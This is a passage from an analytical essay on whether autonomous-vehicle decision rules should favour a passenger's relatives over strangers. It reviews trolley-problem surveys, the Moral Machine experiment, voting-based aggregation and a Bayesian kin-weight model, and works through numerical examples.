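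"Equal treatment" is also vague, because a car needs a decision rule to carry it out. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman therefore replaced it with three specific options. In November 2023 they asked 102 people about three pairs: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each participant saw each pair three times, with a different third option each time: inaction, random choice or alternation. Participants chose inaction 76% of the time it was available, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

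Paulo and colleagues conclude that people mainly want impartiality and prefer to get it through inaction. The first claim is plausible, because a majority chose the third option under all three rules. But participants who chose inaction may simply have disliked the idea of a car actively killing someone, and the experiment can't separate that motive from a wish to ignore personal features. The alternation option is not really blind to status, because a car that alternates between running over doctors and homeless people has to know which is which.

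Support for impartiality depended on how the people differed. Participants chose an impartial option in 90% of the answers about gender, 74% of those about status and only 41% of those about age. Most participants would apparently reject a blind rule in Case A, at least if the two women were strangers. None of these studies asked about relatives. Bigman and Gray included a category called "relation to AV", but it meant whether a person was a passenger or a pedestrian.

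### A car that might kill its owner's child

A parent could accept all of this as public policy and still refuse to buy the car. Under a rule that ignores relationships, her own car might run over her son when it could have missed him. The participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* were already reluctant to buy cars that might sacrifice passengers, but this parent also thinks it is wrong to ask any parent to accept such a risk to their child.

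Impartialists reply that she should choose one rule for all cars before she knows where her family will be standing. John Harsanyi and John Rawls made this kind of reasoning famous in the theory of justice. Even Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, accepted something like it for a coastguard captain who can reach only one of two groups. Everyone with a claim on the ship could have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the larger group, because it improved their chances of being saved.

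Even a mother who cared only about her son would have reason to want every car to save the greater number. If each family's car favored that family's relatives, other families' cars would endanger her son more often than her own would protect him.

This argument works against a strict ranking or a large multiplier, because those rules add deaths, but not against a tie-breaker. When one relative and one stranger are in the road, one person dies under any rule. Someone equally likely to be either faces the same risk with or without the tie-breaker, and might prefer a world in which people's cars rarely kill their own children.

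People are not equally likely to be the relative or the stranger. A man with no car-owning relatives would never benefit from a kinship tie-breaker, and whenever the choice was between him and a passenger's relative, he would certainly die, whereas a coin toss would give him an even chance. Saving the greater number also disadvantages some people, such as a woman who always walks alone and will usually be on the smaller side. The claim that everyone gains is accurate only for people who don't yet know such things about themselves, which excludes most adults.

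Choosing in ignorance can also favor saving the younger person, which German law does not allow. Suppose someone knows only that she will be one of the two women in Case A, with 60 years left if she is the daughter and 15 if she is the mother. A rule that spares the younger woman gives her an expected 30 years, while a coin toss gives her about 19. If expected benefit is a good enough reason to count lives in Case B, it seems to be a good enough reason to count years in Case A. An impartialist who wants to count lives but not years has to appeal to the equal worth of each life, whatever its length, and that appeal does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

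A parent who is persuaded to vote for the blind rule still has a reason to evade it. Her son is safest if every other car saves the greater number and hers makes an exception for him. Under the German system she could not buy such a car, because the federal motor authority approves a driverless vehicle only if it meets the requirements of section 1e. Neither could anyone else whose car might otherwise spare a relative by hitting her son.

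## What surveys find when a relative's life is at stake

Many people would act like the parent who votes for a blind rule and then looks for a way around it. When psychologists ask people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, most say yes if that person is a stranger and no if it is a close relative.

### One relative against five strangers

The experiment closest to Case B took place at a farmers' market in the United States. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues gave 652 people aged 15 to 86 a trolley problem in which a madman has tied five people to the main track. Flipping a switch would send the trolley down a side track, where it would kill one other person. Participants ticked yes or no as quickly as possible to say whether they would flip the switch.

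The 32 versions varied the age, sex and relatedness (r) of the lone person, and each participant read only one. Earlier researchers had given the same people several versions. Someone who answers about a stranger and then about a cousin can guess what the experimenter is studying, so giving each person one version is a stricter test.

| Relatedness (r) | Who was on the side track | Would flip the switch |
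|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stranger | 77.4% |
| 0.125 | Cousin, great-aunt or great-uncle | 51.8% |
| 0.25 | Half-sibling, niece, nephew, aunt, uncle or grandparent | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | Child, brother, sister or parent | 34.3% |

About two-thirds of those who read about an immediate family member would let five people die to spare that relative. But 22.6% of those who read about a stranger also left the switch alone, so kinship does not explain all of these choices. If people who would spare a stranger would also spare a relative, kinship changed the answer for about 43% of people. Their break-even number is above five, but how far above is unknown because every version had five people on the main track.

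The percentages fall at each step, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but one of the steps is too small to rely on. The standard error of a difference between two groups measures how much that difference typically varies by chance. For the two middle groups, with about 160 people in each, it is √(0.518 × 0.482/160 + 0.474 × 0.526/160), or about 5.6 percentage points. The gap between r = 0.125 and r = 0.25 is only 4.4 points, so the results are not good evidence that people would sacrifice a cousin more readily than an aunt. The other two steps, 25.6 and 13.1 points, are each more than twice their standard errors. A cruder division into strangers, relatives and immediate family would fit these answers about as well as a count of shared genes.

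Age mattered too, but mainly for the very young. Only 34.0% would sacrifice a two-year-old, compared with 56.2% for a 20-year-old, 58.5% for a 45-year-old and 62.0% for a 70-year-old. (The paper's regression table gives the coefficient for two-year-olds the opposite sign, probably by mistake, since the text agrees with the percentages.) The difference between the results for a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, the ages in Case A, is about one standard error. Only 22 participants read about a brother, too few to show much about brothers in particular.

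In a second experiment, Bleske-Rechek and colleagues asked 956 students at a university orientation day whether they would pull a lever to save five people on a runaway trolley by killing one person beside the track. Among students in a relationship, 24.8% would sacrifice their partner, compared with 50.0% of single students, who had to imagine having one. The two groups gave similar answers about everyone else, with between 72.6% and 80.3% willing to pull the lever. Genetic relatedness would not predict this special reluctance to sacrifice a partner, because a partner is not a genetic relative.

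Bleske-Rechek and colleagues treat a partner as a reproductive opportunity, but in the story the imaginary partner offered as much opportunity as the real one. They predicted the gap because they expected people in relationships to picture someone specific more easily, which is closer to an explanation based on attachment. They did not measure how close participants felt to anybody, so the experiment can't distinguish the reproductive explanation from the attachment one. It does suggest that in other surveys, people answering questions about a spouse or child they don't have may underestimate their own reluctance.

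### One relative against another

Neither experiment put relatives on both tracks. In *Choosing victims*, Białek, Fugelsang and Friedman (2018) point out that whether a sacrifice is acceptable and whom to sacrifice are different questions, and that people reason differently when they compare options than when they evaluate one alone. Ranking relatives by how readily people would sacrifice each one for five strangers therefore might not settle Case A for a designer.

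In one experiment, participants imagined being a general who had to send one soldier to his death to save three others. When they compared candidates who differed only in age, they preferred to send a 23-year-old rather than a 21-year-old. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, however, found little difference between a victim of 20 and one of 70 when each participant considered only one victim.

Burnstein and colleagues used burning houses to study life-or-death choices and small errands to study everyday ones. Wu, Cross and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing Your Mother or Your Spouse*, adapted both scenarios to compare Taiwan with the United States. In their first study, 443 Taiwanese and 598 European American students imagined being 30, married and living apart from their parents. Some then imagined coming home to a fire, with their spouse and their mother asleep in separate rooms and time to rescue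 only one. In this group, 72.7% of the Taiwanese and 25% of the European Americans chose their mother.

A second study, of 225 students, and a third, of 224 married adults, added more pairs. The table shows the percentage who would save the first person in each pair from a fire or, for the strangers, from a sinking boat.

| Choice | Taiwanese students | American students | Married Taiwanese | Married Americans |
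|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother over spouse | 66.1 | 32.6 | 61.6 | 5.8 |
| Mother over sibling | 66 | 26 | 90.1 | 27.9 |
| Mother over child | 48 | 3 | 21.9 | 1.5 |
| Stranger of 60 over stranger of 10 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

(In their discussion, Wu and colleagues give 26.1% for the American students' choice between mother and spouse, but only 32.6% reproduces their published test statistic.)

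Mothers, full siblings and children all have a relatedness of 0.5, yet the share of respondents who would save the mother over one of the others ranges from 1.5% to 90.1%, so relatedness alone can't explain the choices. A preference for the younger person could explain the American answers but not the Taiwanese ones. Almost all the Taiwanese students would save a ten-year-old stranger over a 60-year-old one, but about half of the same students would save their mother over their own child. Wu and colleagues attribute this to filial piety, the Confucian duty to respect and care for one's parents.

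The choice between mother and child is the closest to Case A, but the daughter in Case A is 20, and a student imagining herself at 30 presumably had a small child in mind. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the question about the spouse always came first and may have influenced the later answers.

Marriage seems to have affected people's choices differently in the two countries. Married Americans were much less likely than American students to save their mother over their spouse, which fits the finding that a real partner is harder to give up than an imaginary one. In Taiwan, married participants and students were almost equally likely to do so. But only 21.9% of married Taiwanese would save their mother over their child, compared with 48% of Taiwanese students, perhaps because more of the married participants had children, though they were also about twenty years older.

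Wu and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for each person and added three ratings into a score from 3 to 18. Among married participants who considered the fire, the Taiwanese averaged 14.9 for their mothers and 12.1 for their spouses, while the Americans averaged 8.8 and 13.8. Differences in felt obligation and closeness helped explain the gap between the countries. But participants rated their obligation after making their choice, so some may have adjusted their sense of duty to fit it.

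If a car maker followed the majority in each place, its cars would hit the wife in Taiwan and the mother in the United States. Researchers looked for the same contrast between Ghana and the United States in *Mother or Wife?*, but participants in that study divided resources, and nobody's life was at stake.

Numbers can still matter when everyone in danger is family. *Hamilton vs. Kant* (Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein, 2012), as cited in *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020), found that people are more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save five when all six are their brothers than when all six are strangers. A multiplier would predict this difference, because if each brother counts as m strangers, sacrificing one to save five gains the equivalent of 4m strangers' lives instead of four. A strict ranking would not predict it, because it would favour saving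 the five in both cases.

### What people would do and what they think right

Most of these participants reported what they would do. A woman can admit she would save her brother over five strangers and still believe she ought to save the five. People also protect their relatives in other situations where they might not defend doing so as a general rule. McManus and colleagues cite Lee and Holyoak (2020), who found adults less willing to report a brother than a stranger for a crime, whether or not the person was clearly culpable. A witness who protects her brother may well agree that the law should require her to report him.

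Wu and colleagues compared choices with norms. In their first study, they asked some participants what people in their society would say a married man should do in the fire, rather than what they themselves would do. The share who said he should save his mother was 77.2% in Taiwan and 23.9% in the United States, close to the shares who would save their own mothers. But participants were reporting what they thought others believed, which may differ from their own moral judgement. Both people in the fire were also relatives, so family loyalty supported either choice. In Case B it supports only one, so the gap between choice and judgement could be wider.

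*In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) reports four studies of how people judge someone else's choice, using both life-or-death and everyday scenarios. In the first three, participants rated both the person and the act as less moral when the person acted impartially than when they favoured someone close to them. Participants seem to have inferred that the impartial person lacked empathy and compassion. The fourth study suggests that people can accept a breach of an obligation to someone close if there is a strong enough reason for it. Saving four more lives might be such a reason.

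These judgements are hard to apply to cars because they are partly about character. Observers may think less of a sister who calmly counts lives because her calmness suggests that she doesn't love her brother, but they can't infer anyone's feelings from a car that counts lives.

In their first study, McManus and colleagues had 209 Americans read eight short stories about everyday favours and rate how good the main character was on a scale from 1 to 7. In one story, John helps a new neighbour move her furniture in. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen for years. Across the stories, characters who had only one person to help scored slightly higher for helping a stranger (6.27) than a relative (6.07). When a stranger and a relative both needed help, characters scored higher for choosing the relative (5.35) than the stranger (4.91).

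A sense of obligation would explain both results. Helping a stranger earns extra credit because nobody is obliged to do it, but it earns less if it means neglecting a relative. Characters who passed over a relative still scored above the neutral midpoint of 4 on average, so participants did not generally think they were bad people. A second study, of 193 people, found the same pattern. In a third, of 304, characters again scored higher for choosing the relative when both needed help, but they got no extra credit for helping a stranger when only the stranger needed help.

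The fifth study is the most relevant to machines. McManus and colleagues gave the characters roles that call for impartiality, such as a professor helping new students, and this time participants thought better of those who helped a stranger instead of a relative. The public might expect some family loyalty from a car if it sees the car as its passenger's helper, but the same loyalty could look like corruption if it sees the car as more like the professor.

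However, findings about favours may not carry over to deaths. In Wu and colleagues' third study, 97.1% of the married Americans asked about errands would run one for their mother rather than their sibling, but only 27.9% of those asked about the fire would save her rather than the sibling. People may favour their mother when the stakes are low but not when they are high, and the same could be true of relatives and strangers.

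### Relatives inside the car

Surveys about self-driving cars show a gap between what people call moral and what they want for their own families. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, describes six online surveys of Americans conducted in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

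In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in such a car alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Participants rated the sacrifice as less moral with a family member on board than when alone, but the average rating with a family member was still above the midpoint of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66 out of 100. They then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to save more people, and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died.

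In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. They gave the program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves. A parent who wants every car but her own to follow the blind rule has a similar preference.

Participants who were unwilling to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers may have wanted to protect themselves, since the scenario put them in danger along with their relatives. But participants gave the car a lower moral rating when a family member was on board, which suggests that the relative mattered too.

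Point of view can change people's answers even when no relative is involved. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked participants how a car should be programmed when it must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. They assigned each participant to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Among the imagined passengers, 32.4% said the car should kill the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of the imagined pedestrians and 30.7% of the observers.

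That difference is modest, and even people who imagined themselves as the passenger mostly chose to sacrifice the passenger. In the first study, taking the passenger's view multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 1.64 compared with taking the pedestrian's view, and the 95% confidence interval only just excluded no effect. The next three studies gave similar estimates, between 1.80 and 1.86. Two later studies gave estimates in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. A survey that describes Case B from the passenger's view may therefore get a different result from one that describes it from the pedestrian's view, even if neither mentions a brother.

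Frank and colleagues found a larger effect from time pressure. Participants with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those with thirty seconds. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues told people to answer as quickly as possible, as did Wu and colleagues, so both studies may have recorded first reactions. Engineers and legislators, however, can spend months on a rule for a car. These results don't show which way more time would move people's answers about relatives, but it would be rash to assume it makes no difference.

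### Whether people hold machines to a different standard

If people expect more impartiality from machines than from one another, they might forgive a sister who steered away from her brother but condemn a car that did the same. Research on robots gives some support to this idea, although much of it concerns the number of lives at stake rather than family ties.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reviews the earlier experiments. In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and others, participants blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save five than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot equally for either choice. They also rated it more wrong for the robot to do nothing and for the human to make the sacrifice. In a later study in Japan and the United States, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act. People apparently care more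 about the number of lives when a machine makes the choice.

Another possible explanation is that participants see a robot that does nothing as useless and wonder why anyone put it in charge, since the only way to save the larger number in these dilemmas is to act.

Sundvall and colleagues studied a choice in which doing nothing was not an option. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three men end up in the water. A lifeguard, either human or robot, can rescue the innocent fisherman or the two men who caused the accident. In the first study, participants judged the robot, but not the human, more negatively for rescuing the guilty pair, even though that saved more lives. Across several experiments and a web survey of about 19,000 people, participants preferred the robot to save the innocent man. When everyone was equally innocent or equally guilty, they preferred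 it to save the two.

So people do not always want machines to save the greater number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that participants held robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stood out in the story. This makes judgments of a car in Case B hard to predict, because two norms could apply. If impartiality stands out, people should criticize a car that spares the brother more than they would criticize his sister for doing the same. If loyalty stands out, perhaps because the story describes the car as the family's own, they might be harder on a car that hits him than they would be on her. The lifeguards had no relatives in the water, so the experiments don't show which prediction is right.

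In some comparisons, people judge humans and machines similarly. In the fifth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, 376 participants rated sacrificing the person in the car to save pedestrians as about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law compel the algorithm than the human, but average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint for both. Agreement was highest for an algorithm saving ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. Chen and Xie also found similar answers about a repairman and a robot until they mentioned the engineers who had programmed the robot.

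A direct test would give some participants a version of Case B in which the sister steers and others a version in which her car does. It would have to ask separately what participants would do and what they think is right, since people's answers about buying cars and about morality differ so much. The stories would also need to specify who wrote the car's rule, because participants might judge the same swerve differently depending on whether the sister set the rule herself, a manufacturer sold it as a feature or a government required it.

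## Turning survey answers into a decision rule

A survey answer covers one situation, and a car will face situations that nobody asked about. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues always put five people on the main track, so their percentages don't show what people would want if there were three, or if one of the five were a cousin. Researchers fill such gaps by preference elicitation, which means inferring what people value from their answers to a series of choices. They use the answers to fit a formula that predicts the choice in any dilemma that can be described with the formula's variables. The formula becomes a decision rule when an engineer programs the car to follow it.

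Turning survey answers into a decision rule usually takes six steps. Researchers choose the features that describe an outcome, such as how many people die and how old they are. They generate pairs of outcomes that differ in those features, often at random, and ask people to choose between them. They then fit a model that gives each feature a weight, so that the outcomes people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Next they combine the respondents' preferences, since respondents disagree. Finally, software scores the options in a real emergency and chooses the one with the highest score.

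Researchers can't estimate a weight for a feature they didn't record, however many people answer. Family relationships also make the pairs harder to generate. To separate the effects of two features, researchers have to vary one without the other, but a 45-year-old passenger can't have a 20-year-old mother. A survey can compare the passenger's mother with strangers her age, but it can't measure how people would treat her if she were 20.

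### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest survey of this kind, run through a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors saw what would happen if a self-driving car with failed brakes stayed on course and what would happen if it swerved, then clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 such accidents. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

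The accidents varied in nine factors: people or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, fit or less fit people, and high or low social status. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect. This is the probability that respondents spare characters with one attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied.

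Suppose a survey asks whether a car should spare one person if that means hitting either one stranger or fifty (the numbers here are invented). The person spared is either the passenger's brother or another stranger.

| | Alternative: one stranger dies | Alternative: fifty strangers die |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents spare the brother | 90% | 20% |
| Respondents spare the single stranger | 50% | 5% |
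| Difference | 40 points | 15 points |

If half the questions involve one stranger and half involve fifty, the average marginal effect of being the brother is 27.5 percentage points. If three-quarters involve fifty strangers, the effect falls to about 21 points, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Neither figure gives the break-even number of strangers, which could be anywhere between one and fifty.

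In the real data, being young instead of old raised the probability of being spared by 0.49, so respondents choosing between young and old people spared the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred sparing women and pedestrians. A lone girl's probability of survival was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's.

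None of the nine factors in the experiment is a relationship between the respondent and a victim, or between a passenger and a pedestrian. The characters are types, such as an elderly man or a female doctor, and the optional questionnaire, which 492,921 visitors completed, covered age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. The Moral Machine therefore offers no evidence for or against a relation rule. Applied to the two cases, its results would favour the daughter because she is young and the five strangers because there are more of them, regardless of any relationship to the passenger.

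Awad and colleagues did not present these effects as a finished rule. They thought policymakers need not follow public opinion about sparing children, but should expect to have to explain themselves if they don't. They also sorted 130 countries into three clusters with different preferences. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, so even a rule about age would depend on whose answers were used to make it.

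Respondents had no button for saying that a factor should be ignored. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that each accident involved at least two factors, so someone who thought age irrelevant could choose on other grounds. If enough people had done so, the effect of age would have shrunk towards zero. They also found one clear gap between what people chose and what they said they wanted. Users' choices in the accidents favoured high-status characters, but their most common setting for status on the site's sliders was equal treatment. A survey that added relatives could easily produce a similar gap, with respondents repeatedly sparing a brother and then saying that cars should ignore kinship.

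### Letting models of voters decide

An average marginal effect describes a population, but a car needs a score for each option. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that produces these scores. They intended it only for emergencies in which the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

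Their data consisted of 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. They described each outcome by 22 features: whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians (the only "relation" in the data), whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 character types. They then added the total number of characters as a 23rd feature.

The system then learns 23 weights for each voter, one per feature. An outcome's score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, plus random noise, because people don't always answer consistently. If outcome x scores d higher than outcome z before the noise is added, the voter prefers x with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when d is 0, 84% when d is 1 and 98% when d is 2. The system searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers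 most probable.

A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights in advance into a single model. In an emergency, the car scores the options with the averaged weights. They prove that, under this model, the option with the highest score wins (or at least ties) under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules qualify, so the designer doesn't have to pick one. However, very little voting takes place, because the car computes a weighted sum, much like the multiplier. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) examines which voting rules suit this step.

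The system's headline accuracy figures compare its averaged model with a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank, applied to the separate voter models. The two picked the same winner in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. These tests measure how much the averaging distorts the fitted models. They don't measure whether those models match the voters, which Noothigattu and colleagues could not check on the Moral Machine data, or whether the choices are right.

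The individual models may be inaccurate, because the average voter made only about 14 comparisons and many different sets of 23 weights can fit 14 answers equally well. In a simulation using invented voters with known weights, 30 comparisons each were enough to identify the group's preferred option out of five 84.3% of the time with ten features, and 74.6% of the time with twenty. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out when they average over so many people. They also mention a Pittsburgh project in which a few dozen people involved in distributing donated food answered up to 100 comparisons each, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A small panel whose members each answer many comparisons may be a better source for a rule about relatives than a million website visitors who each answer a few.

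Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose three voters count each stranger as 1. Two count a brother as 2, and the third counts him as 20. In Case B, the first two would save the five strangers. But the average weight of a brother is (2 + 2 + 20)/3 = 8, so the averaged model saves the brother. Such conflicts were rare among the strangers in the Moral Machine, as the 98.2% shows. They might be more common with relatives, because some people would not give up a brother for any number of strangers, and one very large weight can outweigh many small ones.

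Two other details matter for anyone adding kinship to this system. The 22 features don't include whether the car has to swerve, although the website varied it, so the model can't distinguish steering into someone from failing to steer away. The fitted weights also don't measure how many lives of one kind people would trade for one of another. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a system for matching kidney donors with patients, whose designers used weights estimated from pairwise choices. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. For the same reason, if nine people in ten would spare a brother over a stranger, the break-even number isn't necessarily nine, and may be two if nearly everyone has the same mild preference.

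### A model with a weight for kin

A psychological theory comes closer to what a relation rule needs. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) try to explain how children learn to trade off one person's interests against another's after seeing only a few adults do it. They propose that children learn weights for kinds of relationship, and so can judge cases involving people they have never met.

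The model starts with welfare. Let R_j be the welfare that person j gets from an outcome. Person i, who is choosing, values the outcome at

U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ α_ij R_j

where the sum runs over everybody else. The number γ_i, between 0 and 1, sets how much i cares about other people compared with herself, and α_ij is the value that i puts on j in particular. The model builds that value from relationships:

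α_ij = φ_ij + Σ w_p f_p(i, j)

Each p is one of six kinds of relationship that can carry an obligation: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (a friend or neighbour with whom i exchanges help) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider circle of cooperative people). The function f_p is 1 if i and j have that relationship and 0 otherwise, and w_p is the weight that i gives it. The weights are positive and sum to one, and γ_i is one minus the weight on self. The residual φ_ij covers whatever i feels about j that the relationships don't explain, such as love or hatred.

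A softmax rule turns these values into choice probabilities. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected value. With two actions, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the first value minus the second. The person chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the action with the higher expected value when β is large.

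An observer sees only what people do and has to infer their weights from it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use hierarchical Bayesian inference for this. The observer starts with a prior estimate of the weights and shifts it towards weights that would make the observed choices probable. The inference is hierarchical because they assume that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, which the observer estimates at the same time. Someone who has watched nine members of a community put family first can then make a good guess about the tenth. The observer knows from the start who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but has to infer who exchanges favours with whom.

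Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model in computer simulations, with no human participants. They simulated 20 agents, each with one kin relationship and a place in one of two groups. A simulated learner watched up to 2,000 of the agents' decisions, mostly by its own kin and group. It soon recovered the weights of those agents but stayed uncertain about the other group. The agents chose by the same softmax rule that the learner assumed, so the result shows that a learner could infer people's weights if people choose this way. The simulations did not test whether people do, or estimate how much they value a relative.

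### Case B in the model

Suppose the passenger in Case B gives a weight of 0.1 to every person and an additional 0.3 to kin. Her brother then counts 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the five strangers together count 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The break-even number is 0.4/0.1 = 4 strangers, so the five have a slightly higher total. With β = 5, the model's probability of saving the strangers is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.1)), or about 62%.

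This calculation assumes that one life is one unit of welfare and that the passenger gives no weight to herself, so γ is 1. It also assumes that nobody in the road belongs to her group or has any reciprocal tie with her, so the remaining 0.6 of her weights has no effect, and φ is zero for everyone. Changing γ makes little difference. If she gave herself a weight of 0.2, the probability would be 60%.

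The unit of welfare matters far more, because every gap becomes ten times as large if a life is worth ten units instead of one. In the simulations, where β was also 5, the welfare at stake averaged ten units or more.

| Strangers in danger | Their total weight, against 0.4 for the brother | Model saves them if a life is 1 unit | Model saves them if a life is 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 18% | Almost never |
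| 3 | 0.3 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 95% | Almost always |

The break-even number is 4 in both columns because it depends only on the ratio of the weights. It equals 1 + w_kin/w_all, which is m in the multiplier rule. The percentages also depend on β and the unit of welfare, and researchers can't separate those two using choices alone.

An engineer would have to decide how a car should use the 62%. The softmax rule accounts for people's hesitation and mistakes, and there is no obvious reason to build those mistakes into a car. A car that copied the percentages would hit the five strangers 38% of the time and kill about 2.5 people on average. If it always chose the option with the higher value, it would hit the brother every time and kill one person.

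Other relationships can change the result. If the passenger gives a weight of 0.1 to her in-group and all six people belong to it, the brother counts 0.5 and each stranger 0.2, so the break-even number falls to 2.5. If only her brother belongs to it, the number rises to 5 and the options tie. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe an extension that subtracts a penalty from actions that break a moral rule. Without the in-group weight, if the five are in the car's lane and it has to swerve to hit the brother, a penalty of more than 0.1 for swerving would make sparing him the higher-scoring option.

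The weights of 0.1 and 0.3 are invented, but real answers could supply the ratio. In the farmers' market survey, 77.4% would sacrifice a stranger to save five people, and 34.3% would sacrifice a member of their immediate family. Under the softmax rule, each percentage corresponds to the natural logarithm of its odds, 1.23 for the stranger and −0.65 for the relative. The first figure reflects a net gain of four strangers, so one stranger is worth 1.23/4, or 0.31. The relative's extra weight is the difference between the two figures, 1.88. The break-even number is 1 + 1.88/0.31, or about 7, and a car built on this estimate would spare the brother.

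However, this assumes that people don't mind flipping the switch. If they are so reluctant that only 27% would flip it to exchange one stranger's death for another's, adding that reluctance to the model (a penalty of 1 on the same scale) raises the estimated worth of a stranger to 0.56 and lowers the break-even number to about 4.4. If the engineer then drops the penalty because a machine feels no reluctance, the car hits the brother. The same survey answers can therefore support opposite rules for Case B. To choose between them, researchers would need to vary both the number of people on the track and the side the trolley is heading for.

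### Case A in the model

In Case A the mother and the daughter tie because the model treats kinship as yes or no. Each counts 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the softmax rule saves each of them half the time, whatever the value of β. A cousin would also count 0.4. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose yes-or-no relationships for simplicity, and a designer could use relatedness (r) instead. A cousin would then count less than a daughter, but the mother and the daughter would still tie.

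Other terms, such as reciprocity and group membership, could break the tie. If the passenger and her mother help each other every week while the daughter has moved away and rarely calls, the mother gets the reciprocity weight as well. Group membership could also favor the mother if, for example, she shares the passenger's religion and the daughter has left it, though few people would want a car to count that.

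The third is φ, the passenger's feeling for one particular person. If she is closer to her daughter, so that φ is 0.1 for the daughter and zero for the mother, the totals are 0.5 and 0.4 and the model saves the daughter 62% of the time. This is probably the most realistic way to break the tie, but also the least useful to a manufacturer, because a survey of other people can't measure one passenger's feeling for one relative. She would have to tell the car, and she may not want to.

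Age has no separate weight in the model, but it could affect the result through R. If welfare is measured in years of life, the daughter would lose 60 years and the mother 15, and multiplying both by 0.4 gives 24 and 6. The model then saves the daughter almost every time, but it does so because she is younger, and the same rule would apply equally to strangers.

### Fitting weights to the Moral Machine

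Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a related model to real answers. They kept the weighted sum, the softmax rule (for two options, the S-shaped logistic curve) and the hierarchy of individuals within groups. But the Moral Machine had recorded no relationships, so their model has no kin weight. Its 18 weights are for traits and circumstances, such as being young, old or a doctor. The model treats an elderly woman as a combination of "old" and "female", so answers about other old people and other women help predict choices involving her.

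To illustrate the model, they estimated the shared weights of 99 respondents from Denmark and the individual weights of three of them. They then tested it on data from 10,000 people who had each finished a session of 13 accidents. They fitted the model to the first eight answers of samples of 4 to 128 people and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions were more accurate than those of three simpler models: one with a shared weight for each character, one with shared weights for traits, and one that estimated each person's weights separately, with no group. The last comparison matters most here because eight answers give very little information about a person's values, and the model uses the group's answers to supply what is missing.

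Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 Americans took to make each of 22,451 decisions. People were slower when the model's predicted probability of swerving was near 50%, which suggests that the model captured which dilemmas they found hard. This is reasonable evidence that weighted sums predict how people choose between strangers. It does not settle whether the weights are "moral principles", as Kim and colleagues call them.

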